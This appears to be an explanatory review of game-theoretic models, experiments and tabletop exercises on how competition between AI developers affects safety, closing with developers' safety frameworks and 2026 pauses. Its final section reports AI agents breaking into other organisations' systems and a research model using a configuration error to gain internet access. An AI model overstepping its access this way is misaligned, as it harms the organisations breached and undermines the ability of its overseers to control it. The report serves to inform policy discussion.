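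The payoffs also favour unsafe work by assuming that a safe firm gets none of the prize even when its faster rival has a setback. If the safe firm won the prize in those cases, it would earn 60 a round against an unsafe rival, twice what it would earn by cutting corners too. Each firm would then do best by doing the opposite of the other, and both firms cutting corners would no longer be the natural outcome. Whether the safe firm would win the prize probably depends on the kind of setback. It might after a product recall, but not after an accident that led governments to ban the technology.

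When the finish is far off, regular income matters more in each round than the final prize. Firms that work unsafely risk that income for little gain, so more firms come to work safely. When the risk is low, firms may then be more careful than is good for their own earnings. Believing that the finish is near can therefore make a race more dangerous.

### The price of one more month

A developer deciding whether to slow down has to weigh the danger it would avoid against what it would lose by waiting. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how large a cut in danger would persuade a developer to wait one more month.

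The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to use for capability research. A capable system is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and each step to a stronger system adds danger because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. Safety research continues throughout the period, and its findings reduce both kinds of danger. A developer that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level.

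Hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. The value of a month is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard of the takeoff period. A developer accepts the delay if that value is above a hurdle, which has up to three parts.

Discounting is the simplest cost of delay. Money that arrives a month later is worth 0.25% less. If a common rule sets the same research share for all three developers, they are all delayed equally and none falls behind the others, so discounting is the only cost and the hurdle is 0.25% a month.

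Without a common rule, the hazard externality makes developers less willing to wait. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three stand to gain, so when one slows down, two-thirds of the benefit goes to the other two. A developer that counts only its own third will wait a month only if the delay removes three times as much hazard as a common rule would require, which raises the threshold to 0.75%.

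The contest for the prize adds far more. In the model, a head start of one year multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5, and the prize makes up half of everything at stake. A one-month head start is then worth about 2.5% of what a developer expects to gain. Since the developer counts only a third of the hazard, the contest adds three times that, or 7.5 percentage points, and the full hurdle comes to about 8.3%. In symbols, it is

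Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the total value (0.5).

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
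| Separate choices, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

At racing speed, one month of delay by all three developers would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. A developer acting alone would wait only if each month of delay cut the probability by at least that much, about two percentage points.

Research continues even at a 0.06% share of computing power, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months, 0.06% of a developer's computing power is more than the developer's total at the start. Under a milder common rule that delays arrival by no more than a year, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

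### Where Gan's numbers come from

These figures are inputs and outputs of a scenario, not estimates of what will happen. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example also includes the judgement that strict safety checks would lower the probability to about 40%. Gan treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how much researchers learn about safety per month.

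The calibration also largely determines how strong the contest is. Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then makes the contest exactly strong enough to produce that result. At that pace a month is worth 8.3%, and discounting and the hazard externality together account for only 0.75%, so the contest must account for the rest. The calculation shows how strong the contest must be if developers go that fast despite that much danger, but not whether they do.

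The contest and the hazard externality (developers not counting all the hazard from their own work) multiply each other's effects, so the contest's share of the extra risk depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or 91%. If the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average over both orders is 65%. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average is 44%, and the externality becomes the larger cause.

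If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the model can explain developers' haste without a contest between them. Waiting then reduces the danger so little that discounting and the externality alone push developers past the assumed pace. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, but those answers do not assume a full-speed takeoff, and Gan expects they would be higher if they did. Someone who still thinks the danger is that low has less reason to blame the prize for developers' haste.

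The case for waiting depends even more on what developers learn in the extra time. If safety research taught them nothing, delay would only expose everyone to dangerous systems for longer, and a common rule would not slow anyone down. The model also leaves out revenue from customers. A developer loses revenue when it moves chips from customers to research, so it has a reason to do less research than Gan's racing developers do.

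### One firm's restraint, open publication and audits

Gan also works out what happens if only one of the three developers slows down. If that developer cuts capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, since each now has a better chance at the prize and gains less from extra speed. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If the developer cuts only to 10%, the probability is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do the same.

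Like a promise among firms not to automate, a pledge by all three to go slowly would not hold without enforcement.

In the model, developers choose the same slow pace under open publication as they do under a common rule. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead. Each developer's research also moves the whole industry forward, so it raises the hazard and brings forward the gains for all three in the same proportion.

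This result depends on complete and immediate publication. A developer that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start, and one that holds back its best findings can still use those findings to race. Foreign rivals can also read published research, and Gan's model does not cover this. Releasing a finished model, as open-weight developers do, reveals much less than publishing all research immediately.

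Audits without a speed limit do less to slow the race. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, includes audits but no speed limit. If audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, developers in Gan's model would also raise the share for capability research to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, a large improvement, but the same safety share under a common rule would bring it to 4%. Developers would also speed up if safety research improved. If it became 25% more productive, the probability would fall to 63% at the old pace but return to 66% at the faster one.

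The model cannot be used to judge how well the audits would work. An auditor that stopped the release of an unsafe system would also slow its developer down, at least for a while, and that delay could matter more than the computing time the developer spent on safety.

### More firms, and firms that would rather not race

With two developers instead of three, Gan gets a research share of 11% and a 53% probability of catastrophe. With four, the developers put everything except the fixed 5% for safety into capability research, and the probability is 81%. In this comparison, each new developer brings its own computing power. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead let firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. They also find that splitting an industry among more firms moves resources towards speed and makes catastrophe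 more likely.

They also find a critical market size. Each firm expects to gain from someone achieving AGI if there are fewer firms than this and to lose if there are more, yet the firms race even when they expect to lose. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

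As an invented example, suppose ten firms race for a prize worth 100, with a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 50. A firm has a one in ten chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so it can expect 6 from the prize and −20 from the catastrophe, or −14 overall. If it drops out, the other nine carry on, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 39%. The firm then expects −19.5, so it does better by staying in, even though it would prefer that nobody raced. This would explain why the head of an AI company might sincerely warn of disaster and ask for regulation while building the technology as fast as possible.

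Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. More resources make the race riskier when there are many firms, but when there are few, each has something to protect, and more computing power can let it pursue both speed and safety. A limit on chips could therefore reduce risk in an industry with many firms and increase it in one with few. The paper suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, and also finds merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed.

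They are more hopeful than Gan about what one firm's restraint can achieve. In their account, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what a developer keeps even if it loses. When the prize is relatively small, rivals react to a modest slowdown by speeding up. In both models, the commitment has to be believable, which is hard for a company whose rivals cannot see its computers.

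*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to advance when a disaster would hit both. According to Gan's summary, the firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

This seems to conflict with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that public knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous. The effect probably depends on whether firms decide once or repeatedly. If they decide once, knowing that a rival is close only gives a firm a reason to cut safety. If they decide repeatedly, a firm can hold back for as long as it sees its rival holding back, which requires knowing what the rival can do. Openness between developers would therefore help most if they already had something like an agreement to hold back.

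### When firms wait too long

A developer also has to choose when to release a system it has already built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now or test it first and release it later. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is unsafe. If both systems turn out to be safe, the firm that released first keeps more than half of the market.

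In an example with made-up figures, a firm that has the market to itself earns $100 million in the first period if its system is safe and loses $500 million if it is unsafe. Both firms use the same methods, so their systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a one in five chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases immediately and has the market to itself therefore loses $20 million on average in the first period. The second period counts three times as much as the first.

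| Firm's expected profit ($ million) | Perfect tests, first mover keeps 80% | Tests miss one unsafe system in 20, first mover keeps 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait | 120 | 105 |
| Firm releases early, rival waits | 172 | 102 |
| Firm waits, rival releases early | 48 | 118 |
| Both firms release early | 110 | 110 |

If tests are perfect and the first-mover advantage is large, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. So both release early and earn less than if both had waited, and one time in five the public gets two unsafe systems that a test would have caught.

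When tests are imperfect and the first-mover advantage is small, each firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does. Each would like the other to release first and find out whether the technology is safe. Neither releases early, although both would earn more if both did.

In a middle case, where tests are perfect and the first mover keeps 55% of the market, each firm prefers to wait if it expects the other to wait, and to release early if it expects the other to release early. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. A firm might be persuaded not to race in this case, which is impossible when racing is the better choice whatever its rival does. A race also becomes more likely when the firms' systems share more risks, since a first mover gains most from its head start when its rival's system is safe too.

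Firms in this model wait longer than is best for their own profits, but the delay can still be good for society. Choi and colleagues find that it is usually best for neither firm to release early when an unsafe system would do great harm to society. The model assumes that a firm can undo its mistake by withdrawing the system, so the model fits a faulty product better than a disaster that nobody can reverse.

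Choi and colleagues show how liability could correct the hazard externality for a firm without rivals. Suppose an unsafe system does $1 billion of harm, and the firm and consumers share the benefits of a safe one equally. Because the firm receives only half of the benefits, it will choose the right time for release if it pays for half of the harm, or $500 million. Full liability would make it too cautious. But even the right liability would not stop two firms from racing, because each would still gain customers by being first. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct rules on release, such as those in the EU's AI Act, and for measures that reduce the advantage of releasing first.

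### When customers pay for accidents

Competition can also push firms towards safety, if they lose customers after accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency damages its reputation or pays a fine. The agency can pay for additional safety training to make such accidents rarer.

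An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others. Safety training is therefore worth more to the agency than to the industry as a whole, which gains nothing when customers move between its members. As a result, competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Gan's developers hurry because they also want to take customers from rivals, but these agencies do so by being safer.

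Adding competitors can still make each business less safe, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. Suppose the businesses' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, accident rates fall in proportion as the amount of safety data grows, and the provider has added no safety training of its own. Under Tsoy's formulas, each of five competitors then has about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximise joint profit, but about 17% less than each of two competitors would have.

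The provider may also invest too little in safety, because its safety training helps every business that uses the model, while the provider receives only part of that benefit in fees. A minimum safety standard can raise investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's result depends on leaving out catastrophic risks. An agency notices bad legal advice and has a reason to pay for better advice. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm people other than its customers, and it could hardly tell which provider offered more protection. Both kinds of model can therefore be right about the same developer, since competition may make its chatbot more reliable while giving it less time to find out whether its next system is safe to build.

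### Assumptions that change the answer

The table shows what competition does to safety in each model and which change in the assumptions would remove or reverse the effect.

| Model | Main assumption | Effect of competition | What removes or reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | A firm can be safer only by going slower | Lowers safety, most of all in a close race | A lead at least as large as enmity, which allows full safety |
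| Bova and colleagues | The winner shares its prize with causes that its rivals value | Lowers safety less | A large enough pledge, which allows full safety |
| Han and colleagues | The finish is near, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast | Lowers safety when the chance of a setback is 33% to 78% | A higher chance of a setback, or a distant finish, either of which makes firms work safely |
| Gan | Developers learn about safety while they wait | Shortens the takeoff period and raises the risk | Complete and immediate publication, which slows developers to the common pace; if safety research teaches nothing, slowing down raises the risk |
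| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety | Raises the risk as the number of firms grows | Few enough firms, in which case more resources for each lower the risk |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A disaster would hit both firms | Sustains racing when the risk is low | High risk, which rules out endless racing |
| Choi and colleagues | The first mover keeps more of the market | Leads firms to release too early when that advantage is large | A small advantage and imperfect tests, which make firms wait too long for their own profits |
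| Tsoy | Businesses pay for the accidents they cause | Raises safety above the level that maximises joint profit | Harm that falls mostly on outsiders, which businesses have little reason to prevent |

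## Experiments and exercises in which players run the race

All of these models make assumptions about how firms decide. Researchers can check some of those assumptions by having people play a small version of the race and recording their choices.

Economists have studied tournaments, in which pay depends on rank, since at least the 1980s, well before AI races became a concern. In Zizzo's 2002 patent race experiment, players competed repeatedly under uncertainty about the technology and the course of the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews these studies. Players often took more risk when it could improve their rank, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the money. But the effect varied with the rules, the player's gender and whether the player had won or lost before. Few of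 the studies let players go faster by being less safe, with a danger that built up as they did so. Fernández Domingos and Han designed a race with both features.

### The rules of the race

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The players' average age was 28, and 44% came from South Africa. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on the race.

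Each player ran a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Players also earned a small number of points in each round. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 points more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did.

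At the end, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if all of them were. A player who lost the race faced no setback.

In this invented race, player A falls behind and then catches up:

| Round | A chooses | B chooses | A's total steps | B's total steps |
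|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5 | 6 |

If the race ends here, A has 8.4 points from the rounds and 100 for winning. Three of its five choices were Unsafe, so with a maximum risk of 60% it has a 36% chance of a setback and can expect about 69 points. If A had kept choosing Safe, it would have lost the race with 4.2 points. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, A could expect about 50 points from catching up. The prize is so much larger than anything else in the game that the size of the risk hardly matters for a player in A's position.

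The risk matters more over a whole race. The table shows a player's average earnings over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Player's average earnings (points) | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
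| Player always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival, so two players would both choose Safe if they trusted each other and Unsafe if they didn't.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's general appetite for risk to affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. As a measure of appetite for risk, each player had first picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This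 choice did not predict behaviour in the race.

They later recruited the 10% group, whose players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between the groups is small to moderate, and the level of risk may not have caused it. In the 10% group, 69% of players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

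The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as when the rival had chosen Safe. For example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. Players who opened with Unsafe also chose it somewhat more often later.

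Some of this apparent copying may not be real, because when two people who both like to go fast are paired, each will seem to be responding to the other. The effect is weaker in Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allows for such differences between pairs. When the players are level and the player's own last move was Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raises a 50% chance of the player choosing Unsafe to only about 57%, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. People also tend to copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments without a race, so the copying may have little to do with racing.

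The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, each step of lead was instead estimated to raise the odds by about a fifth. The true effect of falling behind could be larger than these estimates, because people who often choose Unsafe also tend to be ahead. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

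Even if players who are behind choose Unsafe more often, fear of losing may not be the reason. Only the winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe and collect an extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. In a real race, an unsafe system can do harm even if the company that built it finishes second.

### Without outsiders, customers or laws

Every player in the experiment had a rival, and the prize was always the same, so the experiment can't show how often people would have chosen Unsafe if they had been working alone or for a smaller prize. The comparison with people working alone matters most for the claim that racing reduces safety, and a future experiment could easily make it by giving some players no opponent.

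The players also bore the whole cost of their own setbacks, without the hazard externality in Gan's model, so they had more reason to be careful than a developer would. But a setback cost them only a couple of pounds, while a developer could lose its business.

The players also had no board, customers, regulators or reputation to protect. Any of these might hold a real company back, or push it to go faster if its investors were impatient. Because these differences could make companies either more or less careful than the players, the 56% is weak evidence of how often companies would cut corners. The players' responses to each other are more likely to hold for real companies, at least where companies can see what their rivals are doing.

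### Language models in the same race

Language models are much cheaper to test than people, and a researcher can run thousands of races with them, but those races may not tell us anything about people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. They also fitted a statistical model to each group to see which facts about the race best predicted the group's next choice.

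| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Gap between the players |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | Rival's last move |
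| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but it hardly reacts to its rival. The rival's last move accounts for 7% of the predictive weight for this model, compared with 48% for people. If a researcher used it to test whether companies would be safer if they could see what their rivals were doing, the researcher would probably find no effect, even if people would have responded strongly. Claude Sonnet 5 responds to its rival much as people do, but it chooses Unsafe less than half as often as they do.

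These predictions are also far from perfect. For people, they were only slightly better than guessing, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every low-risk decision and almost never when the risk was high. On average it chose Unsafe 33% of the time, about the same as if it had done so only at the lowest of the three risk levels. According to the earnings table, choosing Unsafe only at that level is the best plan for two players who can count on each other to do the same. Opus could in effect count on this because each model played against a copy of itself. People played against strangers and chose Unsafe more than half the time even when it was a poor choice.

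People also varied much more than the two Claude models. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each race into 11 common patterns, and people's races included all 11. Both models' races fell almost entirely into two patterns, each beginning with a round in which both players chose Safe. Some of the human variety probably comes from facing different opponents, which the models never did.

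A sentence or two of instructions could greatly change how a model played. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive had one of six levels of appetite for risk. The share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the most risk-loving description than under the most cautious one, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. An executive who asked such a model how much safety to give up for speed might get an answer that reflects the attitude implied by the question.

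The same problem could affect larger simulations. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), language models play AI companies that divide their effort between research, safety and products. The instructions describe one company as "frontier-focused" and another as "research-first", and descriptions like these may determine how much effort each puts into safety before the simulation starts.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% about expected earnings. When they presented the same game with a different story or replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with letters, the model's choices shifted by as much as 34 percentage points. Larger models probably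 understand the game better, but nobody can tell whether they do from their choices alone.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two GPT models. Theory mostly predicts that extra competitors make a race less safe.

| Unsafe choices | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

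Neither model became steadily less safe as more companies competed. This is weak evidence against the theory, because adding a company also changed the payoffs in each round, and Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a description that favoured risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from the rules of movement, since a company that often chooses Unsafe is likely to take the lead.

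### Tabletop exercises

Players in a tabletop exercise can bargain, spy, and sign or break treaties, while players in an online experiment can only press one of two buttons. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

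Four teams of two or three people play, usually as two governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. In a turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions, such as passing a law or poaching a rival's staff, and divides its research effort among the available technologies. It may keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is roughly AGI, and a team that deploys it must roll to find out whether it is safe.

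The players knew more about AI than Prolific's users do. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and staff of AI companies played four of the games. Others were held at universities, think tanks and insurance companies. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members already tend to worry about AI risk.

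The companies nearly always raced. They told governments how important safety was but put most of their research into capabilities, and turned to safety only when the most advanced AI was close. Some tried to get governments to pay for the safety work, so that they wouldn't bear the cost alone. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team did.

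The players knew about the danger, but the game's structure encouraged them to take the risk. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting would give up their chance to win and gain them nothing. A real company can delay a release and still compete the next month. The game therefore resembles a race in which the first system decides the outcome, and its results may not apply to one in which companies keep releasing new models.

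Even in the game, being first often didn't decide the outcome. Several teams frequently finished together, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending for all of them. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events and could erase a lead within a turn. Most of the models of competition between firms leave out sabotage and theft, both of which make a lead less valuable and give the leader a reason to hurry.

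Governments in the game mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. In a typical game, world stability might start at 7 out of 10 and fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The game's design partly explains why governments fell behind. Its designers had companies race ahead unless governments acted early, and they deliberately made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality.

An exercise like this is weaker evidence than an experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han gave every pair the same rules, changed one number between groups and counted every choice. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* ran each game somewhat differently, had no comparison group and decided many of the outcomes themselves. They had also helped design the game, partly to teach people about the risks of AI. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games, so the findings depend largely on three people's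 memories. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

The players' backgrounds also limit what we can learn about states from the games. Nearly half the games took place in Britain, and many players felt less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. The facilitators report that China usually behaved more consistently than the United States and took safety at least as seriously, but this reflects how mostly Western players imagine China.

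The exercises are more useful for finding moves that a simpler model leaves out. In the games that went well, governments usually worked together, and some teams paused development before reaching the most advanced AI to allow time to check its safety. The teams that refused to wait faced that choice later, at deployment, when the prize was within reach.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the technology jointly. In some of these, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with large research resources chose to cheat. The players made this choice themselves, but the facilitators decided how hard cheating would be, and made it harder when the parties had put more effort into checking on each other. The benefit of such checks was therefore an assumption of the game.

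## What AI developers promised and did when rivals were close

AI developers have written down in advance when they would hold a system back. Most do this in a safety framework, a published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before training or release. Several of these frameworks allow a developer to apply weaker safeguards if its rivals do.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and requires safeguards for each. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released such a system. It must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the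 rival's.

If a rival released a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and did little to prevent this, anyone with bad intentions would use it instead of an equally capable OpenAI model with strong safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent less harm than before but inconvenience its customers just as much. But if every developer had this clause and kept its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the most careless developer, safeguards across the industry would be nearly as weak as that developer's. The condition on overall risk could prevent this, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

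In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." This condition is looser than one that requires a rival to release something dangerous, because it is met if other developers do not adopt similar rules.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, has a similar effect without a clause about rivals. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome if it could not reduce the risk. On a plain reading, Meta may continue once a rival's model makes the same catastrophe possible, because Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable it.

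Anthropic had promised the most. In 2023 it pledged to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. A new policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is close to how the leader behaves in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where a firm can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. It also means that Anthropic's promise lapses in a close race, when the danger in the model is greatest.

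### Pauses after the summer's incidents

The frameworks dealt mainly with the release of finished models, but the problems in 2026 arose during training and testing. In July, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Altman acknowledged the gap in the frameworks that month. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that a training run is safe enough to start, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

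On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. According to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Competitors carried on, and xAI released Grok 4.6 that month. OpenAI probably lost few customers by pausing, because it still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and used most of the chips it took away from Astra-class models for other work.

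Anthropic also held back some of its training that summer. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had paused its higher-risk training environments (the practice tasks for reinforcement learning) for several weeks. It said it had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, so this pause did not keep new models from customers for long either.

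OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September it stopped training its most capable models and running them internally, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. On the third day of the pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

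METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

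OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, later said in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. The competitive effect of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to see. OpenAI stopped its rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and the successor took nearly two months to arrive. Meanwhile, at least one commentator thought Opus 5.5 had put Anthropic clearly ahead. But the sales growth that OpenAI reportedly forecast to investors in October suggests that it did not expect the delay to lose it many customers.

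### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. No particular failure had forced the delay. Amodei (2026) set out the company's reasons and a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the models better against theft and to bring their behaviour closer to what people intend. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

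Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also about a third of the four months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones. But the delay is small compared with how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a year that included six weeks of complete standstill would still bring as much progress as 21 months did previously.

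Google released Gemini 4 Neon during Anthropic's delay, and on 29 November Google DeepMind said self-improvement had caused a leap in Gemini's abilities.

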